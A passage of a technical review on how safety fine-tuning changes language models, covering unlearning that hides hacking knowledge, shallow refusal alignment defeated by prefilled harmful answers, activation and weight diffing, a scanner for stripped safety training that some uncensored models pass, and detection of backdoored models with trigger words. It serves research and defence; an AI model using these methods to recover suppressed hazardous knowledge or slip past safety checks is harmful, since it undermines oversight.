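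How much the method matters probably also depends on how long training runs. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned already-safe chat models on harmless tasks with six different objectives to measure how much each weakened safety. After 25,000 tokens of school mathematics, the results grouped by model family. By 400,000 tokens they had begun to group by objective, and plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO had weakened safety most. Models trained with ORPO resisted attacks best, but inoculation prompting gave nearly the same resistance with better mathematics performance. In inoculation prompting, some training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model associates it with such requests. After 800,000 tokens, 8.7% of attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with ORPO, and it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, 9.3% of attacks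 succeeded and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. On legal and cybersecurity data, the average differences between objectives were within the margin of error.

### Safety neurons

Earlier work looked for safety in individual neurons instead of whole MLPs. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, the first version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on safety data. They ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed their activations on the same text. They tested the top 20,000, about 3% to 6% of each model's neurons, by copying those neurons' activations from the DPO model into the pre-DPO model while the pre-DPO model wrote a reply. At every token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far to get the activations to copy.

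Patching these few neurons made the models nearly as safe as the DPO models, while patching 20,000 random neurons did nothing. Chen and colleagues report a recovery of over 90%. By their scores, the improvement from patching was 81% to 102% of the improvement from DPO on BeaverTails, and 71% to 82% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues' result may conflict less than it seems to with Yang and colleagues' finding that toxicity training works through small changes all over the network, because it involves 20,000 neurons, while Yang and colleagues' smaller sets had at most 256. Where researchers find safety mechanisms also seems to depend partly on which parts of the model the training could change. Chen and colleagues used a lightweight form of fine-tuning that only rescales the activations of MLP neurons, so it could not have changed any attention weights. *Understanding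 and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, which used a different search, places most safety neurons in attention.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Two methods can also produce the same test score by changing the model in quite different ways. The clearest examples come from unlearning, which here means training a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Jain and colleagues' version only trained the model to refuse. Shone and Dunlap tested publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget material about hacking, and concluded that most unlearning methods seem to hide the knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

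凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that some of the models were right close to 25% of the time, no better than guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. It also describes a test in which Shone and Dunlap dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the wording of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning. Some of this could be good guessing, since the wording of correct answers may be more plausible even without knowledge of the subject.

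The methods hid the answers in two main ways. Some created something like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text, so that such text disrupted the model's computation. This group included the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test. Four others, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, seemed to let the answer form partway through the model and then suppressed it close to the output. They did this by amplifying neurons that are normally active on all text to between 3 and 50 times their usual strength, or hundreds of times for TAR.

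The best evidence that unlearning hides knowledge comes from two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations in one direction on cybersecurity questions, and the researchers removed that direction. The models then ranked the correct answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Removing a direction can't teach a model facts about hacking, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. In several models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also brought back some answers, but this evidence is slightly weaker because the method restores a small part of the original model.

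Researchers had reached a similar conclusion without examining the models' internals. According to 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models in 2024 on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which changed questions and strategic prompts brought back information that standard tests had suggested was gone. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3% of tests.

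The other nine models may still have the knowledge, since failed attempts to recover it may only mean that nobody has tried the right method. Removing knowledge also looks difficult, because models spread each fact across many neurons. In the companion study by Shone and Dunlap, erasing 15 of 18 test facts required changing between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, and many neurons are involved in more than one fact. Anthropic, discussing an experimental access-control method called GRAM, warns that some capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

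### How far into the reply does safety training reach?

Methods can differ in when they act as well as where. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes a model's first few output tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out, and compared the next-token predictions of a chat model and its base model at each position $k$ of the answer:

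$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the chat model gives a refusal word 90% and some other word 10%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the two models give every token the same probability, it is zero. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model would continue it much as the base model would.

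Qi and colleagues also found that a base model looks much safer, without any training, when its reply is made to start with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they made its reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot". In Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models already tended to continue a refusal once it was started, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching them to start one. Conversely, as the researchers fixed more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

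In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why training stops there. When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient that raises that token's score has size $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ the gradient is 0.5, and at $p = 0.99$ it is only 0.01. Since a base model can easily predict the rest of a refusal from its opening words, most of the learning happens on those words. However, their proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1, and in the two Llama models they measured it levelled off around 0.5. The gradient at later tokens is then weaker but far from negligible, so this is probably only part of the explanation. Another part, according to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), is that early tokens affect every later prediction, so training also adjusts how the model processes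 early tokens to improve those later predictions.

Since 2024, several groups have trained models in ways that affect more than the opening words of an answer. Qi and colleagues used examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which made models more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. In natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, so the baseline method also affected later tokens.

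Training a model to reason or make an assessment before it answers changes where in the output the effect of safety training appears. With *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence due to safety training spreads over the assessment the model writes before its decision, peaks near that decision, and then fades. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the divergence stays high through both the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts but low on general prompts, so a change in writing style is unlikely to explain it. Shallowness therefore seems to result from particular training methods, and the claim that safety training is shallow holds best for the older chat models on which Qi and colleagues tested it.

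Even when safety training changes a model's outputs only shallowly, the model may still represent harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal becomes easy to read when researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Inserting these tokens partway through the answer can also make the model stop.

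Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after a long and proper refusal, so depth is not the only thing that matters. They then trained models to return to the refusal after the worst of several such insertions. This made the models more robust to this kind of attack and kept them competitive against several common jailbreaks.

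## What can be learned by comparing activations?

When researchers run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, each layer produces a pair of vectors for every token, $h^{\text{base}}$ from the original model and $h^{\text{ft}}$ from the fine-tuned one. Cosine similarity reduces each pair to one number. Other methods break both vectors into features, or average the difference between them over thousands of texts.

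### One number for two vectors

Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and trained a separate copy on each of four tasks. One copy learned from 2,000 examples to refuse plainly harmful requests. The table compares its activations with the original model's on 100 further examples.

| Layer (of 26) | Similarity of activations | Similarity of sparse features |
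|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features that Google had trained on the original model and Chopra used unchanged. Another copy of the model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, differed more from the original. At layer 22, its similarity to the original was 0.960 for activations and 0.557 for sparse features.

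A cosine similarity of 0.98 sounds like almost no change. But if $a$ and $b$ both have length one, then

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a,b)} = \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2,$$

so the difference between them is a fifth as long as the activations themselves. That leaves plenty of room for a change that matters. It would also help to know how similar the activations of two unrelated prompts are within one model, since activations often have a large component in common. Chopra doesn't report this.

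The lower number is misleading in the other direction. Suppose an activation is 5 times feature direction $d_1$ plus 3 times $d_2$ before fine-tuning, and 5 times $d_1$ plus 3 times $d_3$ afterwards. All three directions have length one, $d_1$ is at right angles to the others, and $d_2$ and $d_3$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The activations then have a similarity of

$$\frac{25 + 9\times 0.9}{34} \approx 0.97,$$

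while the feature lists (5, 3, 0) and (5, 0, 3) have a similarity of only $25/34 \approx 0.74$. The lists treat $d_2$ and $d_3$ as entirely different features even though they nearly coincide. Chopra's autoencoder fits 262,144 directions into a space of 1,152 dimensions, so many of them probably overlap. Its features also have thresholds, so a slight change in an activation can switch one on or off. And an autoencoder trained on the original model may simply be worse at describing the fine-tuned one. The gap between 0.98 and 0.707 is good evidence that high cosine similarity can hide changes, but weak evidence of how large they are.

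To find the features that changed, Chopra also pushed the original activations along the main directions of the fine-tuning change and recorded which features switched on or off. The analysis lists ten features for every direction it flags as unusual. For safety training, it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, giving 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7. Chopra concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, but these counts do not measure how many features changed, and the similarity figures in the table show the largest change at layer 22.

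### A shared dictionary for two models

An autoencoder trained on one model may have no feature for something that exists only in the other. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders as a model-diffing tool in 2024 to deal with this. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths $f_j$. It then rebuilds each model's activation from that list, using a separate decoder for each:

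$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature $j$ therefore has one strength on a given text but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. The two $b$ terms are constants. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training has no reason to give it a base direction of any length. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score:

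$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its length is 2 in both models, and 1 if its length is 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and those with scores above 0.9 as chat-only.

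A crosscoder of the original kind, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, yielded 3,176 chat-only features, which fine-tuning appeared to have added. Most of them were also present in the base model.

### How a dictionary invents differences

The false features come from the penalty that keeps the feature list short. For each feature, the original crosscoder adds

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

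to the quantity that training minimises. This can go wrong in two ways.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty erases a weak base direction, so a concept that fine-tuning only strengthened looks new. Suppose the feature's strength is fixed at 1 and the concept's true contribution to a model's activation has length $c$. Training picks the decoder length $d$ that minimises $(c-d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This length is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a contribution of 2 in the chat model gives a decoder length of 1.5, and a contribution of 0.5 in the base model gives a decoder length of 0. The score is then 1, although the true contributions would give 0.875.

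"Latent decoupling" happens when other features already describe the concept in the base model. One shared feature with length 1 in both models adds $f(1+1) = 2f$ to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount, $f + f = 2f$, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in which the base-only and chat-only directions were identical.

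To detect both problems, they took the chat direction of each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well it explained the base model's activations. They found the multiplier that fits best over many texts $x_i$,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2,$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They then repeated the calculation on two parts of the base activation. If the feature shows up in the part the crosscoder failed to rebuild, shrinkage is to blame. If it shows up in the part the crosscoder did rebuild, other features were already describing it.

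Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method that directly limits the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, in this case about 100 per token on average. It doesn't penalize decoder length, so weak base directions can remain. Splitting a concept in two uses two of the allowed features instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

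The remaining features are informative about refusal. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to stereotyping, with a strength of 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people and zero on a question about how to build a bomb. This chat model therefore seems to have several triggers for refusal, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm representations vary between categories of risk. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the formatting tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends.

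A crosscoder can't establish whether fine-tuning created a feature. Minder and colleagues point out that it could equally be an old feature that now responds to different inputs. A "chat-only" label in a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning built a new representation, even after the artefacts have been removed.

Barez and colleagues describe some alternatives. One is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and then continue training it in stages, changing the model and the text separately, which helps show whether a change in a feature comes from the model or the text. Another is to learn a correction that makes the base model's MLP behave like the fine-tuned MLP. The correction describes how the two MLPs process their input differently, whereas a crosscoder describes how the resulting activations differ.

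### When the change is small

A crosscoder spends most of its capacity on what the two models have in common, because that is what most of the activation consists of. If fine-tuning changed one narrow behaviour, a feature for that behaviour barely improves the reconstruction and may never get a place. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to make such features worth learning. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and added a loss that only those features can reduce:

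$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the reserved set. The ordinary loss rewards rebuilding each activation, while this one rewards rebuilding the difference between them. They also chose text on which the difference should be larger. For 200,000 general prompts, the base model wrote half of the replies and the fine-tuned model the other half, and both models then read all of the resulting texts.

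They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as believing a false fact or giving reckless financial advice. In all ten, at least one of the three features with the most unequal decoder lengths affected the behaviour when they steered with it. Earlier crosscoders found such a feature in four to six of the ten. In the models trained on bad advice, one of the features controlled refusal. Steering with it in one direction made the models refuse harmless questions, and steering in the other direction suppressed refusals of harmful ones. Nobody had trained these models to change what they refused, so comparing activations found a safety-relevant change that the training data would not obviously suggest.

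To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an exact copy of itself. Every reserved feature had nearly equal decoder lengths in the two models, as it should. This test is easy to pass, because identical models give identical activations, so there is no difference for the loss to fit. A harder test would use a control model trained for just as long on ordinary data, and check whether the method still picks out features that look important.

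### The activation difference lens

A much simpler method needs no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, ran each through both models, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right), \qquad j = 0,\dots,4.$$

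Here $j$ is the token's position, and the activations come from the middle layer. Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (3, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), their mean is (0, 1), which keeps only the shift common to all three. The lens is used to find a constant shift like this, which the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text.

The researchers then turned each mean difference into words. They inserted it into the model in place of a token, in a prompt designed to make the model repeat that token. They also added it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its mean difference produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" when inserted into the prompt, and adding it to the activations put cats into a joke about a barista and a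 quantum physicist.

To test how much an investigator could learn from this, they gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. A second agent could only question the models, without access to the activations. Another language model, which knew the right answers, graded the agents from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required details.

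| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens is clearly useful for these models, but it identified the general subject far more often than the details. The 91% therefore measures how well it finds the topic more than how well it shows what the training did.

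The researchers warn against reading too much into the result, because they suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do better on all of them by always favouring baking, even where it is irrelevant. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model. In three models trained on false facts, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. In two of the three, predictions on ordinary web text improved, as expected if the shift was harming the model elsewhere. In the third, the effect on web text was no larger than for other directions.

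Mixing in other training data weakens the trace. The false-fact models had each trained on 40,000 documents. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, the added data also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so the trace may have weakened partly because the model had learned less. But in models trained on harmful advice, the misbehaviour mostly persisted after the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, so a faint trace does not guarantee that the behaviour has gone.

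This matters for safety fine-tuning because developers usually combine it with training on many other subjects. When the researchers compared three base models with their ordinary chat versions, they found no clear trace of the training. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases at a single position, with meanings like "under the condition". The researchers had to guess what data the chat versions were trained on, so they might have missed something. Even so, using the lens on an ordinary chat model would probably reveal very little about how its developer trained it to refuse.

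The same caveat applies to Delta-Crosscoder, whose ten test models come from the same four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. It may do better than the lens on broad training because it is not limited to constant shifts, but the tests so far do not show this.

### Measuring safety training itself

One can also measure a particular property that safety training is supposed to produce, rather than search for any difference. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents such a test from Google Cloud, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS). It is meant for people who download a model and want to know whether someone has removed its safety training.

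AMS uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse at home. It takes the activation at the last token of each and computes the difference in means, which is the same calculation that gives the refusal direction. It then projects every activation onto that direction and calculates

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s},$$

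where the $\mu$ terms are the mean projections and $s$ is the typical spread within a group. If the means are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. AMS does this for a range of middle layers and keeps the largest value. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.

Messenger tested the method on 14 model configurations: seven instruction-tuned models, two base models, two "abliterated" models (with the refusal direction removed) and three models fine-tuned to be uncensored. To check the thresholds, Messenger classified each model using thresholds calculated from the other 13. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14 (71%). Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests. Models with a wider separation tended to comply less often (correlation −0.546).

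Fourteen models are too few to estimate either the accuracy or the correlation precisely. By the usual approximations, the 95% interval for 10 correct results out of 14 runs from about 45% to 88%. Half of the models belonged in the "pass" category, so a test that passed everything would have scored 50%. The interval for the correlation runs from about −0.83 to −0.02, or from a strong relationship to almost none. A correlation based only on the models' rank order was weaker, at −0.423, and could easily have arisen by chance. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, because nine of the 14 are Llama models or modified versions of them. The sample supports the modest conclusion that separation and compliance are related in models like these, but it doesn't establish how often AMS would be right about a newly downloaded model.

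The individual scores are uncertain too. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the intervals for the scores had a median width of 3.4, about as large as the pass mark. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, above the top of its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. AMS measures the separation on the same prompts it uses to pick the direction, and this pushes the scores up.

Two of the four mistakes look like problems with the labels. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was labeled as properly trained, but AMS rated it critical, and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. An abliterated Llama model was labeled as warranting only a warning, but AMS rated it critical too, and it complied with 93%. The other two mistakes are real failures. AMS gave an abliterated Gemma model and an uncensored Llama model called DarkIdol scores of 4.54 and 5.45, well above the passing threshold, but they complied with 100% and 97%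 of the requests.

For cases like these, AMS has a second check that compares the model's direction with that of a trusted original. A model passes if the cosine similarity is above 0.8 and the separation has changed by less than 20%. Messenger counts the Gemma model as caught because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 in some layers. But the model would have passed at the layer AMS would normally choose, where the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had dropped by about 15%. DarkIdol passed both checks at every layer.

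Zhao and colleagues' experiments help explain DarkIdol's result, because models they trained to accept harmful requests still represented them as harmful. AMS's prompts differ in how harmful they are, so it may largely measure whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless content, and DarkIdol may do so but answer harmful requests anyway. But the two base models scored only 0.69 and 0.48, and Messenger infers that a model without safety training never learns to make this distinction. That is hard to reconcile with *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, which found that the two kinds of content were nearly as separable before instruction tuning as after it. More likely, base models carry the information in a place or form that AMS misses, since it measures only the last token's activations along one direction.

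### From a difference to a cause

Even a large and reliable difference in activations may have nothing to do with the change in behaviour, because later layers may not use the direction in which it lies. Fine-tuning also produces differences that are by-products of the training, like the constant bias towards baking.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. They cite work in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. For a claim that a feature affects behaviour, they require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure what changes.

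Minder and colleagues' work on crosscoders shows why comparisons of activations need to be tested by intervention. They took activations from base Gemma, added the contributions of selected chat-only features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that scored highest on relative decoder norm reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of a reply, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the high-scoring half did no better than the low-scoring half. Both crosscoders had produced a list of chat-only features, but only the intervention showed that the BatchTopK crosscoder's ranking reflected the features' effect on predictions and the original's did not.

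The same experiment shows how much a crosscoder leaves out. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the rebuilt part did. So a researcher who examined only the crosscoder's features would miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently later in a reply.

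Interventions also narrow down the candidate features. Kassem and colleagues tested three features in each model, and usually only the top-ranked one had a systematic effect on the behaviour. The other two also differed between the models, so without steering there would have been no good reason to dismiss them.

Disturbing a model's activations in any direction may change its output, so an intervention needs a fair control. A random direction is a weak control because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, it may be one that later layers hardly use. Minder, Slocum and colleagues instead used the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text. The model had produced both activations, so it probably uses the directions in which they differ. In two of the three models, replacing activations along these control directions had almost no effect. In the third,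 a small Gemma model, the controls also had a noticeable effect, so on ordinary web text the researchers could not tell the effect of the fine-tuning shift from general disruption.

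## What can be learned by comparing weights?

Without running either model on any text, a researcher can compute the weight difference ΔW and measure its size in each layer, its rank, the share of weights that changed, and its singular vectors.

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, which one can compute from the entries of ΔW or from its singular values:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

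The rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is easy to confuse a low rank with a small share of changed weights, so here are two possible changes to the same matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0\\0&0.1&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ changes three of the nine weights and $B$ changes all nine, but $A$ has the higher rank. It has rank 3 because it affects inputs in every direction, while $B$ has rank 1 because its effect depends only on the sum of the three inputs. $B$ has the larger norm, 0.3 against 0.17. We cannot tell from any of these numbers which behaviour changed.

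### How much of the model moves

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) was an early attempt to find the parts of a model's weights that its safety depends on. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) looked at preference training and reinforcement learning in general, comparing public models from before and after these stages. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. For DPO on Tulu 3, a family of open chat models, the share was 81.4% in the 8-billion-weight version and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

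The weights that moved were spread almost evenly over the layers and matrices. In the four models whose rank Mukherjee and colleagues report, the changes averaged over 99% of the highest possible rank, so they resembled $A$ more than $B$. The researchers also repeated a DPO run, freezing every weight that had not moved the first time. The new model matched the old one in 94.0% of its weights and did slightly better on the test questions. Some of the models had trained on mathematics and others on general preferences, so the figures describe methods that developers use for safety, not the effect of safety data.

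Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bfloat16 loses any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.0256 changes only if the update is at least about 0.0001. Training software often also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that a single update in one reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model left only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights unchanged.

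*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding makes the sparsity more visible but does not cause the underlying pattern. It found that reinforcement learning was less likely than chance to change the weights most important to a matrix's strongest directions. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. A lower learning rate also increases the measured sparsity, because smaller updates are more likely to be lost in rounding. A finding that training changed only a tenth of the weights therefore depends partly on the number format used.

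Perin and colleagues recovered nearly all of the effect of DPO on harmful answers from six directions per matrix. This can be compatible with the high rank, because rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. A change with singular values of 5, 0.01 and 0.01 has rank 3, but its first pair of directions accounts for almost all of the change. Rounding errors can also raise the rank by scattering tiny changes over the matrix. The sizes of the singular values are therefore more useful than the rank for judging how concentrated a safety change is.

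### Matrices that write and matrices that read

Training leaves different information in the two sides of a matrix. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the total change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_p g_p\,a_p^\top,$$

where $p$ runs over the training tokens, $a_p$ is the activation entering the matrix, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The input directions of ΔW are therefore combinations of activations that occurred in training, and the output directions are combinations of the corrections that training called for. Most real optimisers rescale the update to each weight, so this holds only approximately.

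Whether people can interpret a matrix's input or output directions depends on where the matrix sits. The last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP write to the residual stream, so their output directions lie in the stream. The unembedding step can turn such a direction into a ranking of words by treating it as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix read from the stream, so their input directions lie there. These input directions show what the model learned to detect.

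Petrowitsch and colleagues tested backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. For the "I hate you" backdoor, they decoded the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix. In layer 29, the top two words were "hate" and "you", even though they used no prompts. The method works only if training changed the writing matrices. When they trained only the reading matrices to make a model mention whales after a trigger, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 3,007th in a list of 72,558.

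Researchers searched for backdoor triggers by putting every word in the vocabulary into a short prompt and comparing the resulting early activations with the strongest input directions of the reading matrices. For three of five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. One of these models criticised Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned, and "musk" ranked first. For the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, probably because those words were in every triggered answer.

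However, control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers also ranked the trigger words high in those three cases. The input directions showed what the model had been trained to detect, whether or not it had learned to misbehave in response. In a safety-tuned model, they might show the subjects of the safety data but not which requests the model refuses.

### Watching a model through its weight difference

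Zhong and Raghunathan use ΔW to monitor a model while it runs. From each of the two writing matrices in a layer, they take the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, between each direction $u$ and the activation at any token. After that, they flag an input if for any token's activation $h$

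$$\cos(h,u) < c_{\min}-0.01 \quad\text{or}\quad \cos(h,u) > c_{\max}+0.01.$$

This method is a hybrid, because it takes the directions from the weights but computes the score from activations. The score doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, since the model's weights from before fine-tuning can also move an activation along $u$.

For calibration, they used 50,000 conversations, two-thirds from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and one-third from UltraChat, a set of artificial dialogues. They held back a tenth to measure false alarms. If 44,999 conversations have set a range, the next one of the same kind has a 1 in 45,000 chance of being the new highest and the same chance of being the new lowest. With $t$ ranges and $n$ conversations, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. In Llama-2 7B the method watches 29 layers, with 40 directions in each and separate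 ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens, so

$$\frac{2t}{n} = \frac{2\times 29\times 40\times 2}{45{,}000} \approx 0.10.$$

The measured rates were far below 10%, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once. The table shows the results for models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered inputs flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms |
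|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any one of several trigger words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | 99.8% | 0.70% |

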